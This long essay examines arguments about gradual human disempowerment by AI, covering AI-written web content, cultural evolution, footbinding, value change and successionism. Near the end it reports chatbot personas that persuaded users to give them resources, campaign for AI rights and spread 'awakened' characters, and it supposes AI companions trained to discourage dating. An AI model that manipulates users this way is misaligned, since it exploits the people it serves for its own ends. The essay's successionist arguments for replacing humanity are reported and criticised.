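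Estimates of how much of the whole web is AI-written depend heavily on how researchers handle detection errors. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, put the share in August at about 24% of pages in all languages and 33% of English pages. Both teams used the same detector, but Pew reported the share of pages it flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English pages, corrected for missed and wrongly flagged text, and adjusted their sample to match the web.

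Visokay and colleagues also ranked sites by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from well-connected sites. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, such as a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder. The share was 11.6% on the roughly 900 best-connected sites, which include those of the Internet Archive and the European Union. All the groups started below 5% in 2019, so AI text has spread on the best-connected sites too. But it is less common on the sites that people are more likely to reach by following links. Many readers arrive through search engines and apps, so the ranking is only a rough guide to what they read.

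Counts of web pages and songs also leave out what chatbots write for individual users, which usually doesn't appear on a website. Bestvater and colleagues note that around half of American adults use chatbots, and that 24% of all adults do so daily.

In an experiment on a news site, reported in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), some readers got AI-written answers when they searched the site. The answers made up about 6% of the words these readers were shown, counting the full text of every article they opened. They also opened articles containing 6.8% more text than other readers did, so the AI answers added to their reading of journalism rather than replacing it.

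People seem to have little appetite for mass-produced AI songs and articles, but many seek out AI text that answers their own questions. Demand may therefore slow the spread of the first kind of AI-made culture while speeding up the second.

### Whether audiences can tell, and whether they mind

Listeners can't avoid AI music if they don't recognize it. In a 2025 test for Deezer, people heard two AI songs and one human song, and 97% couldn't tell them apart. If passing meant labeling all three correctly, about one person in eight would have passed by guessing at random. Only 3% passed, which suggests that the songs misled people or that many people declined to guess.

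People also misjudge their own playlists. In the 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% brought at least one fully AI-generated track. The two figures cover different people, and the second counts anyone with even one such track in a large library, so this doesn't show that anyone listens to much AI music.

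Newspapers also rarely tell readers when they use AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that a detector flagged 9.1% of recent articles as partly or fully AI-generated. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI.

Whether people mind is harder to establish, because they may enjoy AI's work when they don't know its source. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked trained writers and AI models to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. Readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. Some of the AI passages came from models that had only instructions and examples, and others from versions of ChatGPT that the researchers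 had trained further on a single author's complete works. The table shows how often each group judged the AI passage better written. (The figures for AI with instructions only are conversions from the study's odds ratios.)

| Readers | AI with instructions only | AI trained on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| 28 people with graduate training in creative writing | 27% | 58% |
| 516 general readers | 57% | 70% |

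The extra training and the writing cost a median of $81 per author. The training also made the text harder to detect. A leading detector caught 97% of the passages from models given only instructions, but just 3% of those from the specially trained models. If publishers adopt this method, estimates of AI's share of the web could miss the AI writing that readers like best.

General readers hardly agreed about quality, so their preference reflects many different tastes. The expert readers agreed more and strongly preferred human writing until the models were trained on the authors' books. Expert critics might therefore have slowed the spread of AI prose in 2025, but only of prose produced by ordinary prompting.

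AI labels may not change readers' opinions much. In *Know Your Author* (2026), about 250 people rated short fiction that carried a human author's name, an AI label or no label. The average ratings were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance. A modest dislike of AI authorship could easily go undetected in a study of this size, but a strong one would probably have shown up.

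People say they care more than these ratings suggest. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 80% wanted labels on AI music and 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated tracks, though 61% said they would listen to some at least once out of curiosity. Deezer has promised to add a switch before the end of 2026 that hides AI music from search results. The number of people who turn it on will be better evidence of demand than another survey.

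Labels and filters will also matter less if people let AI assistants choose for them. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had people and AI models compare stories by the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's versions, sometimes under false labels. The false labels swayed the models more than the people. Models also favored AI-written product descriptions that human judges mostly rejected, so an assistant's choices could be a poor substitute for its owner's.

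These tests measured whether people liked a song or a page of prose, not whether it harmed them. Davidson's argument requires people to turn away from culture that is bad for them, but someone might love an AI-written novel that does them good or an AI companion that slowly isolates them. To find out whether demand limits harmful culture, researchers would need to follow people for years, identify those whose media habits had made their lives worse, and see whether they and their friends changed their habits.

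## The reply that human culture never reliably served human interests

Long before AI, people kept up customs that hurt them, sometimes for centuries. If this was normal, then culture was never roughly compatible with human interests, so premise 1 is false and AI can't take away an alignment that people never had. Both sides accept that some customs were terrible, but they disagree about whether anything reliably got rid of the worst ones, and how quickly.

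The survival limit, which eventually stopped the Xhosa cattle-killing, works partly through competition between groups. On this point, Kulveit and colleagues cite Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who have built mathematical models of cultural evolution since the 1980s.

### How competition could favor good norms

Darwin wondered why people make sacrifices for their tribe when a selfish member would do better. He answered that a tribe with many brave, loyal and obedient members would defeat most others. Many biologists doubt that genes for these traits spread this way. People who marry into another tribe or flee to it bring their genes along, so the tribes soon become too genetically similar for competition between them to change much.

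Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, argue that selection between groups can work for culture. A newcomer can adopt the local customs, though her genes stay the same. People tend to copy the majority, and neighbors punish anyone who breaks the rules, so groups can stay different even while people move between them.

One of their examples is the Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan. Nuer customs about bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's, helped the Nuer maintain larger tribes than the Dinka. The Nuer could therefore field bigger forces, and in the 19th and early 20th centuries they expanded rapidly into Dinka territory. Many Dinka survived and joined Nuer tribes.

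Some evidence also suggests that groups differ enough for competition to matter. ASU News' *Is human cooperativity an outcome of competition between cultural groups?* (2020) describes a field study of four ethnolinguistic groups in which between 10% and 20% of cultural variation was between groups, compared with typically less than 1% of genetic variation. But Robert Ross and Quentin Atkinson had argued in 2016 that such large differences can come from gradual change across a landscape, with no sharp boundaries between groups, which would leave less for group competition to act on. *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca* (2016), based on fieldwork in two regions with many ethnic groups, found no support for two of the theory's central predictions: that the cultural group is the unit that evolves, and that selection makes cultures more uniform.

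Manvir Singh, Luke Glowacki and Richard Wrangham proposed instead that self-interested people create social rules, partly by cooperating and partly by coercing one another. If they are right, the rules will often suit whoever was strong enough to impose them.

A bigger problem for premise 1 is that norms can win out without being good for the people who live by them. The Nuer gained land, but an ordinary Nuer herder may not have lived better than a Dinka one. A norm that sends young men to die in raids could spread if the raids succeed. Competition between groups favors whatever makes groups strong. This overlaps with human welfare, but only partly, since strong groups need food, children and some trust among neighbors but can still sacrifice their members' welfare in other ways.

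### How long it takes

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, tested the theory against ethnographic records from New Guinea, where clans often fought and sometimes destroyed one another. A destroyed clan ceased to exist as a group, but most of its members survived, scattered and joined other clans, often ones where they had relatives. They could then take up the customs of their new clan.

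In *The New Guinea Puzzle*, Turchin reports the group extinction rates that Soltis and colleagues calculated. Among the Mae Enga, 18% of clans disappeared in a 25-year generation. Across the New Guinea peoples in the sample, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. These rates are high, but norms would still change slowly. Soltis and colleagues estimated that a single beneficial trait would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

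A simple calculation shows why. Suppose clans with a helpful norm never disappear, while a fraction e of the clans without it disappear each generation. Suppose also that surviving clans fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the norm to clans without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e) per generation. For the norm to spread from 10% to 90% of clans, that ratio must grow 81-fold, which takes ln 81 / −ln(1 − e) generations.

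| Clans lost per generation | Generations needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (lowest rate) | 272 | about 6,800 |
| 16.7% (median) | 24 | about 600 |
| 31.3% (highest rate) | 12 | about 290 |

These figures are optimistic. They assume that every clan that disappeared did so because it lacked the norm, but many must have disappeared because they had fewer fighters or worse luck. The New Guinea records also contained little information about which norms the winners had, so the study measured how fast selection could work but did not show that it favored any particular norm.

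Turchin adds that all this fighting was very small in scale. Mae Enga clans fought other clans that spoke the same language. Whole ethnolinguistic groups rarely disappeared, which is one reason New Guinea still has more than 1,000 languages. If every clan in a language group practices the same harmful custom, a war between two of them can't remove it. Turchin thinks competition between large groups was much fiercer on open plains such as the Eurasian steppe, where one people could displace others over thousands of kilometers. So how well group competition protected people probably depended a good deal on where they lived.

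Norms can also spread faster than clans die out. Richerson's *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* models a population divided into groups, in which people imitate others. Under plausible conditions, norms that benefit a group spread rapidly, and good norms from different groups can combine. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a critical review, distinguishes this kind of copying from selection between groups, because individuals decide whom to imitate or where to move. The distinction matters for the argument about AI because copying is fast enough to have protected people within a lifetime, but it works only if they can see which groups are doing well and understand why.

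Selection may also be weakest on social customs, the ones that matter most to this argument. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* reports that comparative studies have found that traits tied to the physical environment, such as technology, change more slowly than traits tied to social structure. This is possibly because a bad way of building a boat has immediate consequences for survival, while several different social arrangements may work about equally well.

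### Footbinding

In *Sick Societies* (1992), the anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued that a long-lived custom need not serve a useful purpose, and that small traditional societies often kept practices that were bad for them. His cases refute the idea that selection removes every harmful custom. Selection may still limit how harmful customs can become, though, because we can't know from his cases how many worse ones disappeared without leaving a record.

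Footbinding is more informative because historians know roughly how it spread, how long it lasted and how it ended. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) describes how, when a girl was about six to eight, her family bent her four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole toward the heel and kept the foot tightly wrapped day and night. They wanted a pointed foot about four inches long. The first six to ten years were extremely painful, perhaps one girl in ten died, and the survivors were largely housebound.

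Foot-binding appeared under the Song dynasty (960–1279), apparently among palace dancers. It spread to the court, then to the upper classes and eventually to much of the population. By 1835 it affected 50% to 80% of women, depending on the place. Mothers bound their daughters' feet and defended the custom.

According to Mackie, footbinding survived because it was a convention, like driving on one side of the road. Each family wanted its daughter to marry well, and families with sons took bound feet as a sign that a woman would be faithful. The custom could continue even if nobody liked it. Some parents thought it was useless, but if they alone stopped, they would hurt their daughter's marriage prospects, and other families would go on binding.

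Some invented numbers make the trap clearer. Say that a good marriage is worth 10 to a family and that binding costs 4 in pain and ill health. A fraction q of families will let their sons marry only women with natural feet, while the rest insist on bound feet. If a daughter's chance of a good marriage equals the share of families that would accept her, then:

value of binding = 10(1 − q) − 4

value of not binding = 10q

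When q is zero, binding is worth 6 and not binding is worth 0. The two are equal at q = 0.3. Once more than 30% of families prefer natural feet, every family does better by not binding its daughter's feet, although nobody's basic wishes have changed. The threshold depends on the invented numbers, but the example shows how a custom could last for centuries and then collapse.

Something like this seems to have happened. The Manchu rulers tried to abolish footbinding in 1665, with frightening penalties, and failed entirely. An edict in 1847 failed too. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise was the important one, because it created husbands for the daughters. A Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area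 south of Beijing, the proportion bound fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero in 1919. (These are presumably figures for girls growing up at each date, since women's feet did not recover.)

The reformers also publicized the harm and made people aware of foreign disapproval, so it's hard to say how much the pledges achieved alone. Other scholars credit new jobs, schooling and better transport. Mackie doubts that modernization explains the change, and a later case gave his own account some support. In 1998 he learned that villagers in Senegal, who knew nothing of his article, had reinvented the pledge and were using it to end female genital cutting. It had succeeded in Malicounda, and nearby villages were devising their own pledges.

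The case of footbinding damages premise 1. The custom crippled women and killed girls for about a thousand years, and neither the survival limit nor competition between groups stopped it. The Manchus conquered China and disapproved of footbinding, which should have been close to ideal conditions for removing a bad norm, but the Chinese kept it for more than two centuries afterwards.

Kulveit and colleagues say that very persistent harmful customs usually offer some benefit. Footbinding helped a daughter marry respectably, but only because other families demanded footbinding. Such a benefit can keep a custom going without making anyone better off than if the custom had never existed.

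The end of footbinding is more encouraging because people steered their culture deliberately. Those who disliked the custom found one another, made a credible promise to abandon it, and ended it within a generation, after it had survived centuries of cultural selection.

### Hanson's cultural drift

Reformers in China could also point to countries where nobody bound girls' feet. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the world is losing this kind of variety. Ivan's interview with him, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, is subtitled "humanity's superpower is cultural evolution, and we broke it".

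*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* outlines a talk Hanson gave in 2024. He thinks evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and says the same holds for cultures. Some things are easy to vary within a culture. For example, a restaurant can try a new menu, and will close if customers hate it. But one couple can't easily change the age at which everyone expects to marry, or what gives a person status. If a whole culture gets these things wrong, the mistake shows up mainly when that culture does worse than others.

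Hanson thinks this process has weakened, and a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift* gives his reasons. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single elite world culture, so there is less variety to select from. Health, wealth and peace mean that cultures "hardly ever die anymore". The world economy has been doubling in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who push for big value changes that mostly have nothing to do with adaptation. Culture therefore changes faster while selection corrects it less. This is cultural drift, and Hanson told his audience that he was "scared".

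He also distrusts the stories people tell about progress. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says that changes in values usually come at the end of a fight between factions, and that the winners then explain why everyone should be glad. (Whether the winners might be right is a question about how to judge changed values.)

Hanson thinks the main selection pressure left on cultures is that some have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect. Suppose a group makes up 1% of a population and averages 2.5 children per woman, while everyone else averages 1.5. If all the children stay in the culture they were born into, the group will make up half the population after nine generations, or about 225 years. If many of its children leave, it will take longer.

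If Hanson is right, premise 1 may once have been true but was already becoming false before chatbots existed. In Edgerton's view, by contrast, many cultures had serious problems all along.

The difficulty is that Hanson and Kulveit's group judge culture by different standards. Hanson asks whether it is adaptive, which roughly means whether it helps the people who hold it to survive and have descendants. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether it gives people what they want. The two can conflict. Famine and war were powerful selection pressures, and almost everyone is glad to have less of them. Couples who have one child because they want time and money for other things may be part of a maladaptive trend and still be getting what they want. Families are also getting smaller in many countries, so "drift" may be the wrong word for a change that seems to have a consistent cause, possibly people's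 own wishes.

Hanson's point about variety holds under either standard, because a world with one culture has no other cultures to learn from. AI could reduce variety further, because people in many countries get advice from the same few models, and the tests of AI-written product descriptions suggest that those models make similar choices.

### What follows if the premise is weak

If culture never served people reliably, or stopped doing so a century ago, it might follow that AI adds little to an old problem, that it will make the problem worse, or that it could help correct it. These conclusions have very different practical implications, and the historical evidence doesn't support them equally.

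The claim that AI would add little is the weakest form of this reply. Footbinding shows that people can keep up a terrible custom for a thousand years without AI. But its harm was limited because it needed people to carry it on, and a version that killed nine girls in ten would have died out with the families that practiced it. It also took centuries to spread from the palace to the villages, whereas a change to a popular chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people in a day. AI would add little only if the customs it carried stayed within the same limit on harm and spread no faster, and nothing in the history suggests that they must.

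A stronger view is that a bad starting point makes AI more dangerous. The original argument relies on people noticing that something is going wrong and responding through schools, media and elections. Those institutions may already be in poor condition. In the United States, the share of adults in the lowest literacy band rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) examined 1,779 policy issues from 1981 to 2002 and found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organized interests, the majority generally lost. A society that can't correct problems it already knows about may hand decisions to AI sooner and take longer to notice the consequences.

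This evidence comes from one country, and neither finding measures whether culture serves people. Still, it implies that culture already serves people less well than Kulveit and colleagues assume, so gradual disempowerment could start from a lower point.

AI could also strengthen a harmful convention by giving advice that serves each user's interests. In China in 1800, an honest, well-informed AI adviser focused only on a daughter's prospects would have recommended that her family bind her feet. Every other family's adviser would have recommended the same, and each would have been right, given what the other families were doing. Aligning each model with its user would not end the custom, and could make it more uniform by persuading families who had doubts.

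The same advisers might have ended footbinding, though, if they could have talked to one another. Many parents disliked the practice but had no way of knowing how many others would give it up. An AI system that asked them all in confidence could have found out whether enough families were willing, and then arranged the pledge. Families would not have had to wait several centuries for someone to start a society to do this. Richerson and colleagues have a similar hope for their own field. They think that understanding cultural evolution could help institutions keep up with technological change.

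So far this is only a possibility, and a tool that helps people coordinate could just as easily move them to a worse custom. It also matters who chooses which customs to change. Villagers who use AI to find out what they jointly want gain influence over their culture, but they lose influence if an AI system or its owner decides what is good for them, even if that decision ends a harmful custom.

### How much of the argument survives

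Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a footnote, they say they don't claim that societies are just or completely satisfy human preferences, only that there is "some degree of alignment" for AI to undermine. They accept that societies have produced outcomes people now find abhorrent, and call the protection that culture enjoyed "far from perfect". They claim that this protection still set a limit that AI could remove.

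This answer rebuts the charge that the paper romanticizes the past. Someone who has managed money badly for years can still be harmed by losing access to the account. But the answer also makes the argument less alarming in one respect, because losing a weak protection matters less than losing a strong one. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's opening claim that the economy, culture and the state are "fairly aligned", which is stronger than "some degree".

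How much of the argument survives this reply depends on which protection AI would weaken. Competition between groups was probably too slow to matter much. At the median rate in New Guinea, a helpful norm held by half of all clans would reach only about 54% after twenty years. If AI ended that process tomorrow, nobody would notice for generations, and Hanson thinks it has mostly ended already. Proponents would do better to put less weight on competition between groups.

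The need for living people to carry an idea is a different constraint. It rules out very little, since footbinding survived it, but it applies everywhere and doesn't take centuries to work. AI could remove it for some ideas, for the reasons given in the discussion of harmful ideas with a second carrier.

People's best protection within a lifetime was their own ability to compare customs, copy better ones and organize against bad ones. The argument is strongest if AI would weaken that ability, for example by making cultures more alike or by settling questions that people used to argue out among themselves. This version of the argument requires only that people could sometimes fix what was wrong with the past, not that the past was good. People in China did fix what was wrong, although they took most of a thousand years to start.

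## The view that changed values may be better values

Values change in every society, with or without AI. Our descendants will disagree with us, but that doesn't show that they will have lost anything. In 1919, an old woman in Tinghsien, China, might have taken her granddaughters' unbound feet as a sign that the family had lost its standards, but hardly anyone today would agree with her.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture shapes what people want, and note that many past cultures would have found the modern Western emphasis on individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. They think we can still ask how a culture affects people's welfare, but this leaves open whose idea of welfare to use.

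In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that children will always develop values that seem strange to their parents. Patel had pointed out earlier that people would worry about handing power even to a future generation of humans if they expected that generation to be Nazis, and that a Russian unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s should have asked what kind of change was on offer before supporting it. Sutton is right that strangeness is a poor test of whether new values are worse, but Patel's examples show why some test is necessary.

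### Handing decisions to better judges

Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that Kulveit and colleagues seem to treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. He thinks people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could be better in each respect. He compares leaving people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He judges decisions by whether they are good for people or match what people would have wanted. By that measure, handing over decisions could increase people's effective control.

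Suppose a town wants fewer road deaths, but its councillors have argued for years about a dangerous junction. An AI planner redesigns the junction within a week, and deaths fall. The residents get more of what they wanted, even though they made fewer decisions.

This is persuasive when the residents agree on the goal, but less so if the planner also decides how many minutes of driving time a life is worth. *Who's in Charge* makes a similar distinction. People who change their behavior or lose a skill aren't necessarily disempowered, but an AI system that replaces their value judgments with its own may disempower them, even if its intentions are good.

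One of the paper's authors replied that Davidson needed to say whom the AI would be aligned to. If government AI served the state as an institution, officials might come to approve whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, the country could become a dictatorship. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. He also accepted that "well aligned" has to mean more than not trying to kill everyone, and that competition could push people to hand power to AI that falls short of that standard. His argument is therefore a good reason not to rule out handing decisions to AI, but it doesn't support handing them to whatever systems are available.

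### The case for artificial successors

Davidson mostly discusses AI that would serve people, whereas successionists think AI systems could deserve to inherit the world for their own sake. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues for this as a matter of generosity toward future generations.

He starts with two assumptions: that people will be able to build artificial minds with every morally important feature of natural ones, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, prejudice and physical decline. The argument then runs as follows:

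1. It would be wrong to gain a little for ourselves by making future generations much worse off, even if our choice also determined which people were born. Climate change is his example.
2. There is no good way to separate this duty from a duty to make future generations much better off when the cost to us is comparatively low.
3. Human lives are far from the best possible, and artificial beings could have much better ones.
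4. Land, energy and materials are finite, and would do more good supporting those beings than supporting people.
5. Once such beings are possible, humanity should therefore arrange its own extinction and leave them the resources.

Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways to replace humanity. Instead, each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last people would have their artificial descendants for company. He wouldn't stop anyone from having children. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty, and says only that it would be "the good and decent thing" to do.

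He also answers several objections. If struggle and imperfection make life better, he argues, designers could give artificial beings the right amount of both. Improving human bodies would probably be harder than designing new beings from scratch, and those bodies would still need food and space. If human beings add valuable diversity to the world, a few small communities would be enough to preserve it.

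Shiller invites skeptics to treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He thinks it is reasonable to doubt that anyone could ever know whether an artificial mind was conscious. An example with invented numbers shows why this doubt matters. Suppose the Earth could support either 10 billion people with a welfare of 5 each or 20 billion artificial beings with a welfare of 9 each. The totals are 50 billion and 180 billion. If the artificial beings might feel nothing, their total has to be multiplied by the probability that they feel anything, and the result exceeds the human total only if that probability is above about 28%. Many people would want much better odds before giving up the human species.

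Successionism has spread beyond philosophy journals. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025, whose attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The organizer, Dan Faggella, compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness and asked whether AI might carry it further. People may attend out of curiosity, so the guest list doesn't show how many of them agree. Sigal Samuel, who wrote the article, answers that value is always value *to* someone, and that people are valuable to themselves. This reply works well against claims made on behalf of the cosmos but less well against Shiller, because conscious artificial beings would also value their own lives.

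Sutton makes a different argument, that succession by AI or AI-enhanced humans is inevitable. He reasons that nobody governs the whole world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. Even if he is right, this is only a prediction about who will hold power. Sutton himself says the results could be good or bad and that change should be voluntary.

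Shiller imagines people deliberately designing successors with excellent lives, so his argument doesn't support gradual disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues describe it. Competition between companies might instead produce systems that are good at making money and feel nothing.

### A loss that would feel like progress

Kulveit worries that people could come to welcome their own disempowerment. In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, he predicts that "it will probably feel fine", because people will develop a culture that presents giving the future to AI as moral progress.

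*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, another of his essays, suggests how this might happen. An engineer who thinks AI could destroy most of what people value, but builds it anyway, will find it hard to think of herself as a good person. If she comes to believe that AI is humanity's rightful heir, the conflict disappears and she can see herself as a hero. Kulveit expects this pressure to be strongest among people close to AI development and to grow as AI advances. Successionism could therefore spread whether or not it is true.

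But a comforting belief can still be true. Engineers might also accept successionism more often than other people because they know more about AI, so finding that they do wouldn't confirm Kulveit's explanation. His opponents can also give a psychological explanation for resistance to replacement. Shiller attributes it to people's attachment to their own species, which he compares to bias in favor of one's own race or sex. Both explanations may be partly right, but neither shows whether replacing humanity would be good.

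Kulveit's better point is that persuading people isn't the same as making moral progress. A commenter on Davidson's notes hoped that in a free market of ideas, AI would convince people to give up power only if that was right, and thought Voltaire succeeded partly because he was right about a lot of things. But some personas of GPT-4o have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, and Kulveit sees little sign that they did so through better philosophy. People were also poor at spotting false claims in the experiments with expert debaters.

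Sahoo argues that if cultural loss keeps people from noticing it, they won't organize boycotts or vote against it, so governments should set rules before the loss happens.

It's hard to see what evidence could count against the disempowerment argument, because people who seem content might have been captured by AI-produced culture. Suppose 90% of people would say they were happy with their values whether the change had been harmful or harmless. A survey with that result would give us no evidence about which kind of change had occurred.

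The worry should carry little weight in its most extreme form, where AI has shaped every observer and every measure of success, because no evidence could refute it. The same is true of the opposite claim, that people have made moral progress their ancestors were too backward to recognize, if its supporters dismiss every critic as backward.

A more modest version of the worry can be tested, because cultural change is rarely complete. Footbinding shaped the preferences of the mothers who defended it, yet some people raised in the same culture came to oppose it, helped by what they knew of other countries. Communities that adopt AI late, or not at all, could provide a similar comparison. People could also list warning signs in advance, such as rising suicide rates or adults with no close friends. If none appeared over several decades, the worry would become less plausible. Later generations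 might reject some items on the list, but they would at least have to explain why.

Sahoo's own outside measures are less useful for this purpose. One divides the time people spend with other people by the total time they spend with people and AI. A widower who talks only to his neighbors, for an hour a day, scores 1. If he also starts talking to a chatbot for three hours a day, his score falls to 0.25, even though he sees his neighbors as much as before. The measure would detect this change but not whether it was bad for him.

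### Four standards and one case

Suppose that most adults in a country hope to marry, and that sixty years later most of them prefer an AI companion. In one version of this case, a company has trained the companions to keep subscribers, so they quietly discourage dating. In the other, the companions are open about how they work, encourage friendships and are easy to give up. In both versions, people are as happy and healthy as their grandparents were.

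| Standard | Companions that discourage dating | Open companions |
|---|---|---|
| Present preferences, judged before the change | Loss | Loss |
| Present preferences, judged after the change | No loss | No loss |
| Welfare, measured by health and happiness | No loss | No loss |
| Endorsement on informed reflection | Loss, if people would object to the training once they knew about it | Probably no loss |
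| A fair process of change | Loss | No loss |

Present preferences are a poor guide to whether a change in values is good, because the answer depends on which generation we ask. An earlier generation would condemn almost any large change, including the end of footbinding, while a later one would approve of almost any change that had succeeded. People's choices can also differ from what they would prefer. If seven in ten single people stop dating, the other three have far fewer potential partners, and some may settle for an AI companion when they would rather have married, much as Chinese parents who disliked footbinding went along with it.

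Welfare is a better standard because illness and early death are bad for people in nearly every culture. But people disagree about what else welfare includes. If only pleasant experience matters, an affectionate machine that feels nothing could be as good as a spouse. But the machine's users are missing something important if being loved matters, even if they never notice.

Asking what people would want on informed reflection may not settle this dispute, even though it lets them decide for themselves what matters, because getting the information might change them. For example, one woman might live with an AI companion for five years while another is married for five years, and each might end up preferring the life she has tried. Each would know something that the other doesn't. A woman who tried both might have the best information, but her answer could depend on which she tried first.

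Judging the process means asking how people came to change their minds. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Preventing legitimate changes would be harmful because an AI system that protected the values of 1800 would have protected footbinding. Buijsman and colleagues, in *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, are particularly concerned about changes that people don't notice, which they think can alienate people from their own identity. The companions that discourage dating could cause such a change.

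Whether a process is fair doesn't determine whether its result is good. If the Manchu edict of 1665 against foot-binding had worked, it would have ended the custom through threats and spared many generations of girls. Sahoo recognizes a related problem, that a community might vote legitimately for AI-made culture and lose influence as a result. Sahoo would respect the choice but keep the means of reversing it, and admits that this doesn't fully resolve the tension.

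Even so, fairness is probably the most useful of the four standards while a change is still under way. People who disagree about marriage can agree that an AI companion shouldn't secretly talk its users out of it, and they can test the product to check. Measures of health and loneliness could help identify changes that people chose freely but that turned out badly.

### Flourishing without influence

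A society could satisfy all four standards and still lose its influence. Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with the Indigenous peoples of North America. Modern tools have helped many of these peoples make more elaborate traditional art, share cultural knowledge online and build stronger ties between tribes, but haven't given them much influence over the states around them. Humanity as a whole might end up in a similar position, making better films and music than it does today while AI systems shape nearly everything else. Kulveit and colleagues say this wouldn't obviously be bad in itself, though people would be much less able to steer how culture changed from then on.

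The comparison with Indigenous peoples shows that a flourishing culture isn't evidence of influence. It fits the rest of the argument less well, because they lost much of their land and self-government through force. Many of them objected throughout, so the loss was never hidden from them.

The comparison also suggests why influence matters even to people who are doing well. A community that has thrived beside a river for decades could lose its home if it has no say when the government decides to build a dam. Sutton points out that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons. That is true of almost any one person, but large groups of voters and workers have often changed what governments do, and they could lose that power too.

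### Is being misled worse than choosing badly?

Suppose AI-made culture does lead people to waste their resources. The commenter on the Xhosa essay who doubted that this would be a special crisis imagined a future in which people own stars, and compared what several of them might do:

- Amy lets AI-made culture persuade her to leave her wealth to a digital copy of herself. The copy keeps modifying itself until it has aims she would have rejected, and her stars produce nothing of human value.
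- Bob avoids digital minds and settles his planets with happy, fairly ordinary societies, like a richer and sunnier Denmark.
- Charles does the same as Bob but rearranges his stars and planets so that they support a hundred times as many people.

If Amy's result is worth 0 and Bob's is worth 1, Charles's is worth 100. Nobody deceived Bob, yet the gap between him and Charles is 99 times the gap between him and Amy. The commenter concluded that being misled differs only in degree from using resources unwisely without AI involvement, and that helping people choose more wisely matters more than protecting them from AI-made culture in particular.

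This helps correct the idea that any outcome people freely choose is acceptable. But the 99-to-1 ratio holds only if a hundred times as many happy people is a hundred times as good. Someone who cares mainly about whether a flourishing human civilization exists at all would see the step from Amy to Bob as by far the larger one.

The argument also treats each person's mistake separately. People who choose without help make different mistakes, so some will do as well as Charles, and others can copy him. If the same few AI systems advise everyone, millions of people could make Amy's mistake at once. Bob's descendants could also learn Charles's trick later, but Amy's stars would belong to a being with no reason to give them back.

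## Do ideas that began with AI already spread through people?

In the spring of 2025, people who seemed to have little in common began posting long, mystical texts about spirals, flames and awakening machines. Chatbots had written most of them. Many of the texts encouraged readers to awaken chatbots of their own, and some readers tried. This is the best-documented case so far of ideas that seem to have started in a language model and then spread between people.

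### What Adele Lopez found

The main source is *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which the software engineer Adele Lopez published in September 2025. Lopez wanted to know what chatbots were doing with users who had developed delusions. She read hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, without AI help. Psychosis was uncommon. More often, a chatbot took on a named character, told its user that it had awakened, and got the user to do things for it, such as helping similar characters to appear elsewhere. Spirals came up very often, so Lopez called the characters spiral personas.

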